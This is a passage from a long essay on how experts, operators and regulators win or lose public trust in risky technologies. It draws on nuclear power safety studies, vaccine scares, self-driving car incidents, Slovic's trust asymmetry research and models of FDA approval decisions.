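In the 1970s, American officials tried to reassure the public about nuclear power with a calculation. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, began the work in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over as regulator, published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

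American commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the formula for crash-free driving, that record showed with 95 per cent confidence only that meltdowns happened less than once every 67 reactor-years. To support a much lower figure, Rasmussen's team had to model chains of failures, such as a burst pipe followed by a breakdown of the emergency cooling. They estimated the probability of each step and combined the estimates.

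Nobody had done a study like the Reactor Safety Study for a whole reactor before. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer wondered before it began, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The study's executive summary set the answer beside more familiar dangers:

| Cause of death | An individual's chance per year |
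|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 1 in 10,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

The summary also compared reactors with earthquakes and meteors. It left society to judge whether the risk was acceptable. Notes under the charts gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. But the table gave the one-in-five-billion figure without a range, and the charts of deaths covered only those soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer. The commission's press release called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

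After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the commission asked seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review the study. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error ranges were too narrow.

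There was too little data for many parts of the calculation. Rasmussen's team had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safety systems at once. On the other hand, they had not accounted for the chance that operators would improvise a solution. The reviewers thought the method was sound and wanted the commission to use it more. They were much harsher about the executive summary, by far the most widely read part, because it played down the possible consequences and the uncertainty.

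In January 1979 the commission accepted these findings. In a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Stephen Lewis (1979), a commission lawyer, circulated a memo in which staff admitted that most of their correspondence about the study had not properly explained its uncertainties.

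News coverage was blunter than the review. Science News (1979) ran the headline "Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC", and The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers that the government had been "peddling" unfounded reassurance. Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Polls can hardly show what the withdrawal alone did to public trust, because the accident followed so soon.

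The study could probably have given an honest range instead of falsely precise figures and still supported much the same comparison for prompt deaths. If the true risk had been a hundred times higher than the table said, an individual's chance of dying soon after a reactor accident would have been 1 in 50 million a year, still 12,500 times lower than the chance of dying in a motor accident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report that draws on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study's results were at most about four times too optimistic and were probably too pessimistic. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, and the Lewis group would not say whether the results were too optimistic or too pessimistic. An honest range for prompt deaths would still not have addressed people's worries about cancer or contaminated land.

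### Yucca Mountain and French nuclear power

Experts and the public also disagreed sharply about nuclear waste. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, about 90 miles from Las Vegas, as the only site the Department of Energy would study for a permanent store of spent reactor fuel. Specialists broadly supported deep burial, and in 1990 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, described a worldwide consensus that deep burial was the safest long-term option.

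For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (1991), Slovic, Flynn and Layman asked people what came to mind when they thought of an underground nuclear waste repository. Danger and death dominated the answers. The researchers traced opposition to the repository partly to old fears of radiation and nuclear weapons, and partly to distrust of the government after it mishandled waste at its weapons plants.

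That distrust came from more than a misunderstanding of the science. The Department of Energy was responsible for both the weapons plants and Yucca Mountain, so its record was relevant evidence about how well it would run a repository. Experts can also agree that deep burial is safe in principle without agreeing that a particular mountain is suitable. And many Nevadans thought it unfair to take other states' waste, an objection that geological evidence could not resolve. Congress approved the site in 2002 over the state's veto, but federal funding ended in 2011 and the repository never opened.

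Slovic and colleagues also compared public opinion in France and the United States in the early 1990s. People in the two countries thought nuclear power was about equally risky, although France got about three-quarters of its electricity from it. But the French had more trust in the scientists, companies and officials who built, ran and regulated the plants, and were more willing to leave decisions to them.

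So people may accept a technology they consider dangerous if they trust those in charge of it. But the French also saw a greater need for nuclear power and more economic benefit from it, so a comparison of two countries can't show how much of French acceptance came from trust.

### Can a car have integrity?

People have to judge both a self-driving car and the company behind it. Researchers have usually assumed that only people and institutions, not machines, can seem honest or well-meaning. Four American studies, with 3,937 participants in total, tested whether self-driving cars are an exception.

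The first, a survey of 455 people, found that trust in the cars predicted support for them even after allowing for perceived risks, benefits and general feelings, but adding trust explained only about 3 percentage points more of the variation in support. The second asked 1,691 people about the competence and integrity of both the car and its manufacturer, using statements about integrity such as "I would trust the AV to have good intentions." People who rated the car's integrity highly were more willing to ride in it, even after allowing for its perceived competence, but the manufacturer's perceived integrity made no difference. In a matching survey of 853 people about aeroplanes, perceived competence made a difference but perceived integrity did not.

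The fourth study was an experiment, because surveys are weak evidence of cause and effect. Each of 938 people read a message about either a car or its manufacturer. The message described its subject as technically competent or incompetent. It also said that the subject did or didn't care about passengers' safety, communicate openly and put the public interest first.

The high-integrity messages produced more support for policies favouring self-driving cars (4.02 versus 3.77 on a 6-point scale) and more willingness to use one (4.76 versus 4.34 on a 7-point scale), whether the message was about the car or the manufacturer. Competence had a clear effect only when the message was about the car.

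Nobody in the experiment read a neutral message, so the difference may mainly show that people avoid a car if they read that it, or its maker, doesn't care about their safety. The favourable messages offered no evidence for their claims, which a dishonest company could make just as easily as an honest one. Even if these messages raised support, they gave people no good reason for it. The researchers say it would be misleading to tell customers that a car acts with integrity.

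### When assurance works

These cases suggest that expert assurance is most persuasive when people learn of a consensus they had underestimated, when the experts have no stake in the outcome, and when the experts have not overstated their case before, though each condition has an apparent exception.

*Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports that messages about this consensus improved attitudes in a small, unrepresentative American sample. But in two experiments in Poland, reported in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (Czarnek and Kossowska, 2024), telling people that scientists agreed that COVID-19 vaccines were safe made them more aware of the consensus but had no significant effect on their attitudes or intentions.

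Timing may explain the difference. Most Czech participants saw the charts before they could get a vaccine, whereas the Polish experiments took place in December 2021 and June 2022, when anyone still unvaccinated had been turning it down for months. The Czech participants also learned whether doctors planned to get vaccinated themselves. The two Polish experiments had only about 1,660 participants in total, so they could have missed an effect as small as the Czech one.

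A consensus also helps only if people trust the group that holds it. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* used more than half a million survey responses and found that trust in American doctors and hospitals fell in every social group between April 2020 and January 2024. People with less trust were less likely to get vaccinated, so the Czech result might be hard to repeat in the United States.

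The consensus also has to be real and current. In *COVID-19 Vaccine Booster Hesitancy (VBH) of Healthcare Workers in Czechia*, a separate survey from November 2021, 78 per cent of medical professionals accepted a booster dose and 15 per cent rejected it. A booster campaign that still quoted the 90 per cent from February would have been misleading. Where experts disagree, as they do about the risks of advanced AI, an honest poll would show the disagreement.

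**No stake in the outcome.** People can evidently trust experts who have a stake in the outcome, at least where they think they need the technology and have confidence in the state. The French trusted their experts more than Americans trusted theirs, even though the French state owned the main electricity company and had staked its energy policy on nuclear power. A reassuring statement from an expert who gains from approval is still weaker evidence, because that expert is less likely to report a danger. The Czech doctors had a more useful kind of stake, since those who took the vaccine would themselves suffer if they were wrong.

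The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary, but the study's method remained in use. *WASH-1400*, a history published by the commission (Bartel, 2016), presents the study as the introduction of risk assessment to reactor regulation. The method survived because engineers could separate it from the exaggerated claims, and reviewers had told them which parts to keep. People who had heard only the reassuring number, and then heard that officials had withdrawn it, had no method to rely on instead.

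## Incidents and the news of them

Operators can choose when to hold a demonstration, publish a safety record or apply for a certificate, but they have little control over when an incident happens or how people hear about it. Many people expect an incident to do lasting damage to trust. The best-known argument for this is Paul Slovic's asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

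In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy at a time when technological and social changes were steadily destroying trust. He did not blame these conflicts on public ignorance or irrationality.

### Slovic's argument

People notice accidents, lies and discovered errors because these are definite events that newspapers can report. Safe operation is much harder to see or count, since nobody can say how many good events a nuclear plant produces by running normally for a day.

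Slovic also argues that people who notice both good and bad events give more weight to the bad ones. Psychologists have found similar patterns in attention, learning and judgements of other people.

Another premise is that people find bad news more credible than good news. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a study in which people read that a food colouring was either safe or harmful. On average, they trusted the message about harm more.

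Distrust sustains itself because people who distrust an operator tend to avoid it, so they miss experiences that might change their minds. They also interpret later events in light of their distrust.

The premise about visibility concerns what news reaches people, and the others concern how they react to it. If distrust affects how people interpret events, as the last premise holds, then trust should too, and people who trust an operator should be slow to turn against it. Slovic recognised this, and his critics have emphasised it.

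### Forty-five events at a nuclear plant

Slovic's main evidence was a survey of 103 students, who read 45 hypothetical news items about a nuclear power plant in their community. They said whether each event would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated its impact on a scale up to 7. They treated each event as though it were the only one, according to the record of the archived data, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998).

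Exactly half the students gave a 6 or 7 to the news that people near the plant had worse health than average, but only 18.3 per cent did so when the news was that their health was better than average. The most powerful good news, that a board of local citizens had legal authority to close the plant, got a 6 or 7 from only 38.4 per cent.

Counting only the highest ratings makes the asymmetry look larger than it is. When Eiser and White averaged all the answers, bad events lowered trust by 4.73 points and good events raised it by 3.07. A bad event had about one and a half times the effect of a good one, which is a clear difference but far smaller than if one mishap wiped out years of trust.

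The two health items are also not true opposites. A badly run plant could make its neighbours ill, but a well-run plant could hardly make them healthier than average. Worse health is therefore much stronger evidence of bad management than better health is of good management, so the students were right to treat the two items differently.

In Eiser and White's chart, a year without problems ranks 23rd among the 26 good events, and five years without problems ranks 14th. The citizen board ranks first, followed by managers who respond to any sign of trouble. The students seem to have cared more about who could intervene than about a clean record. However, they were predicting their own reactions to an imaginary plant, so their answers are closer to stated preferences than to observed changes in trust.

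### Prior attitudes and kinds of news

Most people in these studies were probably already wary of nuclear power, so bad news about it confirmed what they thought. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) tested whether existing attitudes mattered in two surveys, one about the nuclear industry and one about the food industry. People who distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, people who distrusted the industry also found bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than people who trusted the industry found it.

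Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Negative events had more impact than positive ones, but people more inclined to accept the technology reacted less strongly to the bad news.

If prior attitudes cause the asymmetry, it should shrink or reverse for an industry that people like better. White and Eiser (2005) found a reversal in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*. Bad news affected trust more than good news did for nuclear power, but less for the pharmaceutical industry.

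White and Eiser also separated single events, such as an accident, from policies that govern many events, such as careful training of staff. They first sorted Slovic's 45 items in this way, then wrote a new set of items that made the distinction clearer. The average effects on trust in nuclear managers were:

| Data | Kind of news | Rise in trust after good news | Fall in trust after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
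| Slovic's items (maximum 7) | Events | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Slovic's items (maximum 7) | Policies | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| New items (maximum 3) | Events | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| New items (maximum 3) | Policies | 1.69 | 1.68 |

The asymmetry was large for events in both sets of data. For policies it was small in Slovic's data and absent with the new items. Only about 36 people rated the nuclear items in the second study, so its exact figures are uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because a good policy gives more evidence than one good day about how the plant will run in future. An operator who wants to build trust would therefore do better to describe a lasting safeguard than to publicise a success.

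### Bias or sound inference?

In the earlier calculation with two robotaxi fleets, one crash offset the evidence from about 256,000 crash-free miles. Rare bad events can be more informative than common good ones, and the effect is even stronger for dishonesty. Suppose the chance that inspectors find falsified records in a given year is 1 in 1,000 at an honest company and 1 in 20 at a dishonest one. Finding falsified records multiplies the odds that the company is dishonest by 50. A clean year multiplies the odds that it is honest by only about 1.05, so it would take about 78 clean years to offset one such discovery.

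*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests why people lose trust in automated advice faster than they gain it. If someone has learned that a system's advice is always close to the truth, one wild error gives them good reason to think again. But one accurate answer does little to change the mind of someone who thinks the system is erratic, because they already expect it to be right some of the time.

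This explains a sharp fall in trust among people who start out trusting, but it explains the nuclear results less well, because there the people who started out distrustful found bad news more informative than good news, even though they had little trust left to lose. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a plant is well run. Good news with a likelihood ratio of 10 should raise that to 53 per cent, while equally strong bad news should lower it only to 1 per cent. If distrustful people react mainly to the bad news, they are probably discounting evidence that doesn't fit their opinion, unless they have particular grounds for doubting the good news.

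A reasonable loss of trust also shouldn't last indefinitely. A careful person shouldn't be able to predict which way her own opinion will move. So if an accident lowers her trust a lot, each of the many days without one should raise it a little, and over time the gains and losses should roughly balance. Someone who loses trust after every accident but regains none in the years between will end up trusting even a very safe system too little.

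People are partly justified in giving bad news more weight than good news, particularly when it is about dishonesty or a rare and serious failure, but they also do so partly because they already dislike the industry. Polls taken years after an accident offer a rough test, because they show whether opinion recovers when nothing else goes wrong.

### Nuclear power and GM food

Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, collected four decades of polls from up to 60 countries. For each country and year, they calculated the share of people with an opinion who favoured nuclear power, and compared this support before and after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The median fall in support after Chernobyl was about twice as large as after Fukushima and three times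 as large as after Three Mile Island.

Opposition to nuclear power in Europe rose after Chernobyl and then fell back, although support settled below its earlier level. From the mid-1990s acceptance rose again in many countries, helped by the argument that nuclear power could limit climate change. By 2010 the average acceptance score across 23 countries was 0.52, meaning slightly more people were in favour than against. Fukushima then lowered it by about 0.09. The scores measure acceptance, not trust, so some of the recovery may have come from people who still distrusted the industry but worried more about the climate.

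Countries reacted differently to nuclear accidents. After Three Mile Island, opinion of nuclear power became more favourable in France and Sweden. Countries that had reacted strongly to Chernobyl also tended to react strongly to Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84, but across only 11 countries. Bauer and colleagues think that each country interprets a distant accident through its memory of earlier ones.

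They also warn against polls that ask people after an accident what they used to think. An international survey used this method within a month of Fukushima. Comparison with historical polls showed that people overestimated how far their opinions had shifted. News reports based on such polls will exaggerate the damage to public opinion.

Surveys that question the same people before and after an accident are more reliable, and they show modest changes. Eiser and two colleagues had surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant shortly before Chernobyl. When they surveyed the same people again afterwards, opposition had grown somewhat, but each person's earlier attitude still predicted the later one very well. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, found much the same among 463 Swiss people surveyed in autumn 2010, just after the Fukushima accident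 in March 2011, and again that October. Acceptance fell moderately, and attitudes stayed fairly stable.

*Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) found that British attitudes to nuclear power remained remarkably stable after Fukushima, while in Japan trust in nuclear safety and regulation collapsed. Even experts on public opinion had expected a larger effect in Britain. Poortinga (2014) recalls a 2008 prediction that support for new nuclear plants "would change dramatically" after another major accident anywhere in the world.

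The difference is not surprising, because the accident forced more than 150,000 people in Japan to leave their homes and happened under Japanese regulators. British people learned much less from it about their own plants and regulators. Two inquiries later concluded that the accident had been preventable, and that the operator, government and regulators had failed to meet basic safety requirements. But the inquiries reported in 2012, so their findings can't explain the collapse in trust that the Japanese survey recorded in July 2011. Earlier accidents had already damaged trust in the industry, and the previous comparable survey dated from 2007.

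Trust also recovered in a case from the food industry. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) used European Commission surveys to track trust in the companies, universities and governments responsible for biotechnology in the United Kingdom. During the late 1990s, British newspapers heavily covered claims that GM potatoes had harmed rats and that pollen from GM maize could kill monarch butterflies. In 2000, the newspapers reported that farmers had unknowingly planted unapproved GM seed. The share of people with confidence in those responsible for biotechnology fell from 40 per cent in 1996 to 34 per cent in 1999, then rose to 50 per cent in 2002.

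That is the opposite of a fast fall and a slow recovery. James and Marks suggest that knowledge of science may have softened the effect of the bad news. A simpler explanation may be that the feared harms had not appeared and news coverage had become more favourable after 1999. Three surveys are too few to choose between these explanations, but the rebound is hard to reconcile with the idea that lost trust rarely returns.

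### Vaccine scares

A much deeper loss of confidence followed a vaccine scare in the Philippines. In 2016 the government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine made by the French company Sanofi. More than 800,000 children had received it by November 2017, when Sanofi announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had never had the disease before.

*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2019) compares national surveys from 2015 and 2018. The share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82 to 21 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed that they are important fell from 93 to 32 per cent. The questions were about vaccines in general, although Sanofi's warning concerned only its dengue vaccine.

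Parents had some reason to be angry, because the new risk was real and the government had moved quickly to give the vaccine to a very large number of children. But a problem specific to dengue is hardly evidence against the measles vaccine. Politicians and prosecutors also kept the story in the news with hearings and criminal charges, and two surveys three years apart can't separate the effect of that coverage from the effect of the original announcement. De Figueiredo and colleagues estimated in *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence* (2020) that confidence was still below its 2015 level at the end of 2019.

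What officials do after reports of harm can matter a great deal, as the cases of Japan and Denmark show. Both countries offered girls a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, and news media in both reported that some girls had developed pain, fatigue and other symptoms after vaccination. In June 2013 the Japanese health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine, although it remained free. Hanley and colleagues (2015) found in *HPV vaccination crisis in Japan* that uptake in the city of Sapporo fell from about 70 per cent to below 1 per cent.

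A later study of nearly 30,000 young women in Nagoya found no link between the vaccine and the reported symptoms, but the ministry didn't resume its recommendation until 2022. *Impact of HPV vaccine hesitancy on cervical cancer in Japan* (Simms and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the fall in vaccination between 2013 and 2019 would eventually cause at least 5,000 extra deaths.

Uptake of the HPV vaccine in Denmark fell from about 90 per cent to below 40 per cent, particularly after a television documentary in 2015. The Danish authorities kept recommending the vaccine, and in 2017 they began a campaign with doctors and the Danish Cancer Society. About twice as many girls started vaccination that year as in 2016, and uptake later recovered most of the way to its earlier level.

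The contrast suggests that a recommendation matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the Danish campaign caused the recovery, since the scare might have faded anyway. Distrust may not explain all of the fall in Japan either. Once the ministry stopped recommending the vaccine, most families no longer received a reminder, so some girls probably missed it for that reason alone.

In 2021 regulators paused two COVID-19 vaccines while they investigated rare blood clots. American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine from 13 to 23 April after six known cases in almost 7 million doses. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who considered that vaccine safe fell from 52 to 37 per cent. Several European countries had paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March, and in Spain the share who thought it safe fell from 59 to 38 per cent. In Britain, which didn't pause it then, 77 per cent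 still thought it safe.

Confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines held up, so people did not turn against COVID-19 vaccines in general the way Filipinos had turned against vaccines after Dengvaxia. One difference is that someone who was nervous about one COVID-19 vaccine could choose another. The pauses were also short and narrowly targeted. Because the clots were real, the polls can't show how much of the fall in confidence in the paused vaccines came from the pauses and how much from the clots themselves.

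### The Uber death and driverless cars

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the software had never identified her as a pedestrian. It also found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly.

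The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes was 63 per cent in late 2017 and 73 per cent in April 2018, a month after Herzberg's death. In January 2019 it was 71 per cent. On these figures, one death raised that share by 10 points, and most of the rise remained nine months later.

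Herzberg's death may not explain the whole rise, though. A Tesla driver using Autopilot died in California five days later, and that crash was also widely reported. AAA's figures also move a lot without any comparable accident. Fear fell from 78 to 63 per cent during 2017, so fewer people were afraid after the Uber crash than at the start of 2017. It rose from 55 to 68 per cent between 2022 and 2023. The 2018 rise was therefore no larger than some of the ordinary changes between surveys.

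Americans are still wary of driverless cars. Bishop reports that 71 per cent would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable in one. The Miami Herald describes a Gallup poll in which the share who thought driverless vehicles were the safest option fell from 18 per cent in 2018 to 13 per cent, even though many more people now expected them to become common within five years.

Enthusiasm has grown more recently. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a March 2025 poll, found 26 per cent of Americans very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars. YouGov found 25 per cent that September, and its *Driverless Cars* (2026) found 32 per cent in May 2026. The rise since September is a little larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size.

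YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, while their willingness to consider using it rose. An impression score measures whether people feel positively or negatively about a brand, and someone who dislikes a company may still find its service convenient.

Waymo was also expanding into new cities, which gave more people a practical reason to consider it and exposed more people to news of its mistakes. The scores show that public regard can fall without reducing demand, but they can't show whether any particular incident, such as its cars illegally passing stopped school buses, harmed its reputation.

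### Machine errors and human errors

People often judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called one form of this "algorithm aversion". In several experiments, participants had to forecast outcomes such as how well students would do in a business course, and could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

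The participants' choice of the human forecaster is hard to defend as sound inference, because they had seen enough to know that the model was more accurate, and the choice cost them money. They seem to have lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Liu, Du and Xu (2019) found a similar difference for road crashes. *Machines versus humans* reports five experiments in which 1,267 people read about crashes involving either a self-driving car or a human driver. People tended to judge the crash with the self-driving car as more severe, whether someone was injured or killed, and even when the self-driving car had not caused it. They already had more negative feelings about self-driving cars, which seemed to explain much of the difference.

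A better reason to take a self-driving car's mistake seriously is that every car with the same software may share the fault. If a human driver runs a red light, other people learn little about the millions of other drivers. A reasonable person might therefore lose more trust in a robotaxi fleet than in human drivers generally after the same mistake, at least until the company finds and corrects the fault. This argument doesn't apply to crashes the robotaxi didn't cause, or to robotaxi companies whose cars run different software.

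People don't always judge machines more harshly, either. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) studied crashes in which a human and a car shared control and both made a mistake. People put more of the blame on the human. This may have helped the makers of driver-assistance systems avoid blame for faults that were partly their own.

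Trust and behaviour can also recover at different speeds. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants worked with an AI that gave correct advice, then made errors for a period, then became accurate again. Their performance with the AI and their self-reported reliance on it returned to earlier levels, but their self-reported trust did not. This resembles Waymo's brand scores, though the experiment lasted one session and the scores come from a changing public.

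### Accidents and cover-ups

An operator can lose trust because something went wrong or because it hid the fact. In Slovic's survey, a serious accident that the plant brought under control did less damage to trust than almost any other bad event. In Eiser and White's chart of the results, only a failure to give money to local charities did less. Falsified records did the most damage, and covering up a problem and lying to the government were also among the five worst. (Drunken employees and the lack of a proper emergency plan made up the rest of the five, so dishonesty wasn't the only thing that alarmed the students.)

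Eiser and White tested the difference directly. In a new study, 64 people rated eight events at a nuclear plant, made up of four outcomes that the managers either disclosed or kept quiet:

- The managers correctly saw a danger (a hit).
- They correctly judged that there was no danger (an all-clear).
- They failed to see a real danger (a miss).
- They reacted to a danger that didn't exist (a false alarm).

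In the disclosed false alarm, for example, managers shut the plant and warned local people because of a faulty warning system. In the disclosed miss, they admitted in a statement that they had been wrong to ignore corrosion in a storage tank, which had led to a toxic leak.

On a scale from −3 to +3, trust rose by an average of 0.22 when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. People also preferred caution. Trust rose by 0.37 when managers acted as if there was a danger (hits and false alarms) and fell when they did not (misses and all-clears). Eiser and White print that fall as 1.96, but their other averages imply about 0.96. Whether the managers had been right made no statistically significant difference overall.

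The disclosed false alarm raised trust, and by more than the disclosed hit. Trust fell by far the most after a concealed miss, and much less after an admitted one. Eiser and White report similar patterns for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and prescription drugs. They also report that one doctor's mistake lowered trust in that doctor and, to a lesser extent, in doctors generally, which suggests that one company's cover-up could harm its competitors.

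In an experiment with 393 student nurses, Conchie and Burns (2008, *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*) also found that open communication about workplace risks was important for building trust in the people who managed those risks. Their results were still consistent with the asymmetry principle, so openness does not eliminate the asymmetry.

These results probably exaggerate how safe it is to admit a mistake or raise a false alarm. Participants in Eiser and White's study judged single events and did not live through repeated unnecessary evacuations. They also rated managers, not the technology. The vaccine pauses of 2021 were open and cautious, yet opinion of the vaccines fell sharply. Some people may reasonably have trusted the regulators more for acting and the vaccines less because of what the regulators had found.

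The experiment also leaves out cover-ups that succeed. Participants always learned that the managers had kept quiet, but the neighbours of a real plant might never find out. The managers would then lose no trust. An operator that thinks discovery is unlikely therefore has a reason to hide its mistakes. Inspections and protection for whistleblowers weaken that reason by making discovery more likely.

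After a real accident, it is rarely possible to separate doubts about a system's safety from doubts about the honesty of the company that runs it. The company that ran the Fukushima plant had admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety inspection records, and in 2016 its president apologised because a predecessor had told staff not to use the word "meltdown" during the accident. Japanese people had reason to doubt both the plant's safety and the company's honesty, and surveys can't show how much each doubt contributed to the loss of trust.

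The British government's handling of "mad cow disease" has the same ambiguity. Officials and the beef industry maintained for years that there was no evidence of a risk to people. Beef consumption fell in 1990, when a cat caught the disease, but eventually recovered. In March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had caught a new form of a fatal brain disease, possibly from infected beef, and James and Marks report that consumption of British beef fell by 40 per cent. The larger fall in 1996 may reflect anger at false reassurance, or it may only reflect the news that the disease could kill people.

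## What persuades regulators

Regulators show how far they trust a company by what they let it do unchecked. They may accept its test results instead of repeating them, let its engineers approve designs on the government's behalf, or leave its cars on the road while they investigate a fault. Many of these decisions are public, so a regulator's trust is in some ways easier to observe than a passenger's. But there are few regulators, and researchers can't randomly assign them to read different accident reports, so most evidence about what persuades them comes from case studies, in which many things differ at once. The main exception is research on the FDA, which has judged enough new drugs for statistical analysis.

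Someone who distrusts robotaxis can choose not to ride in one, but a regulator has a legal duty to decide and usually has to give reasons that would stand up in court. It can demand data that the public never sees. It also deals with the same few companies for years, so it can learn how far to believe each of them.

Regulators also get more blame for some mistakes than for others. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how approving a harmful drug exposes officials to media attacks and congressional investigations. Delaying a good drug also harms the public, but that harm is much harder to see.

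This matters even if it has no effect on what the regulator believes. Suppose approving an unsafe product would cost the regulator *C*, and refusing a safe one would cost it *D*. To keep its expected cost as low as possible, it should approve only if its probability *p* that the product is safe satisfies:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

If wrongly approving a product is as bad as wrongly refusing one, the regulator only needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the product is safe. If a wrong approval is nineteen times as bad, it needs to be 95 per cent sure, so it may refuse a product that it thinks is 90 per cent likely to be safe. The company may feel distrusted, but the regulator already thinks the product is probably safe and needs more evidence to approve it.

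### The FDA and its reputation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that the FDA's main concern is its reputation. In the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), he says approvals take so long because the agency "doesn't want to make visible mistakes". If doctors lost confidence in its judgement, they would prescribe fewer new drugs.

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. The regulator watches trial results come in and, at each moment, either approves the drug or waits. The harm it has observed by time *t* is:

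*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*)

Here *μ* is the drug's true rate of harm, *σ* is the amount of noise in the results, and *z*(*t*) is a random term with mean zero and variance *t*. An estimate of *μ* from these results alone is *X*(*t*)/*t*, with a standard error of *σ*/√*t*. The regulator has to wait four times as long to halve that error.

Because approval is hard to reverse, the regulator should approve a drug only when its benefits seem to outweigh its dangers by enough to make up for what the regulator could learn by waiting. This is true even though the regulator in the model isn't particularly averse to uncertainty. It starts out knowing more about companies whose products it has often reviewed, so it can approve their drugs sooner. That can happen even if a familiar company has a below-average safety record, so quick approval doesn't prove that the regulator thinks highly of the company.

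Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the FDA had approved more than 40 per cent of the applications from the largest companies but only 15 per cent of those from small ones. Companies with six more previous submissions had reviews about three months shorter. The researchers attribute 30 to 55 per cent of the large companies' advantage to the FDA's familiarity with them, and found no consistent evidence that political influence explained the advantage.

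Companies that have submitted many drugs may also have learned to write better applications, which would speed up reviews even if regulators didn't trust them more. The test of political influence was also fairly weak, because its lobbying data came from 1997 and 1998, near the end of the study period.

*Arbiter of science* (2012), an analysis of 839 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004, found that companies with high scientific standing got faster approval. The advantage was larger after a major drug had been taken off the market, when one might expect officials to rely less on a company's name. Standing in unrelated fields also mattered more than standing in the drug's own field, which is hard to explain if officials were using it only as evidence about the drug.

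Regulators can make mistakes when they rely on familiar companies. In a model by Carpenter and Ting, a regulator is more likely to approve a bad product from a large company than from a small one when testing is short. The model predicts the opposite when testing is long.

News coverage also affects enforcement. The FDA's drug divisions sent companies warning letters more quickly when the press criticised how well those divisions protected consumers, and more slowly when coverage was favourable, but only in periods of heavy coverage. Nearly all the criticism was that the divisions enforced too little.

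Fear of blame can also make the FDA work faster. Carpenter says the FDA approves arthritis drugs faster than asthma drugs, although asthma kills more people, because arthritis patients are better organised. By contrast, nobody can identify the people a safer car would have saved, so they can't lobby for it. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes Carpenter's finding that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines more often drew serious safety warnings later. He thinks officials hurried to avoid criticism for being late.

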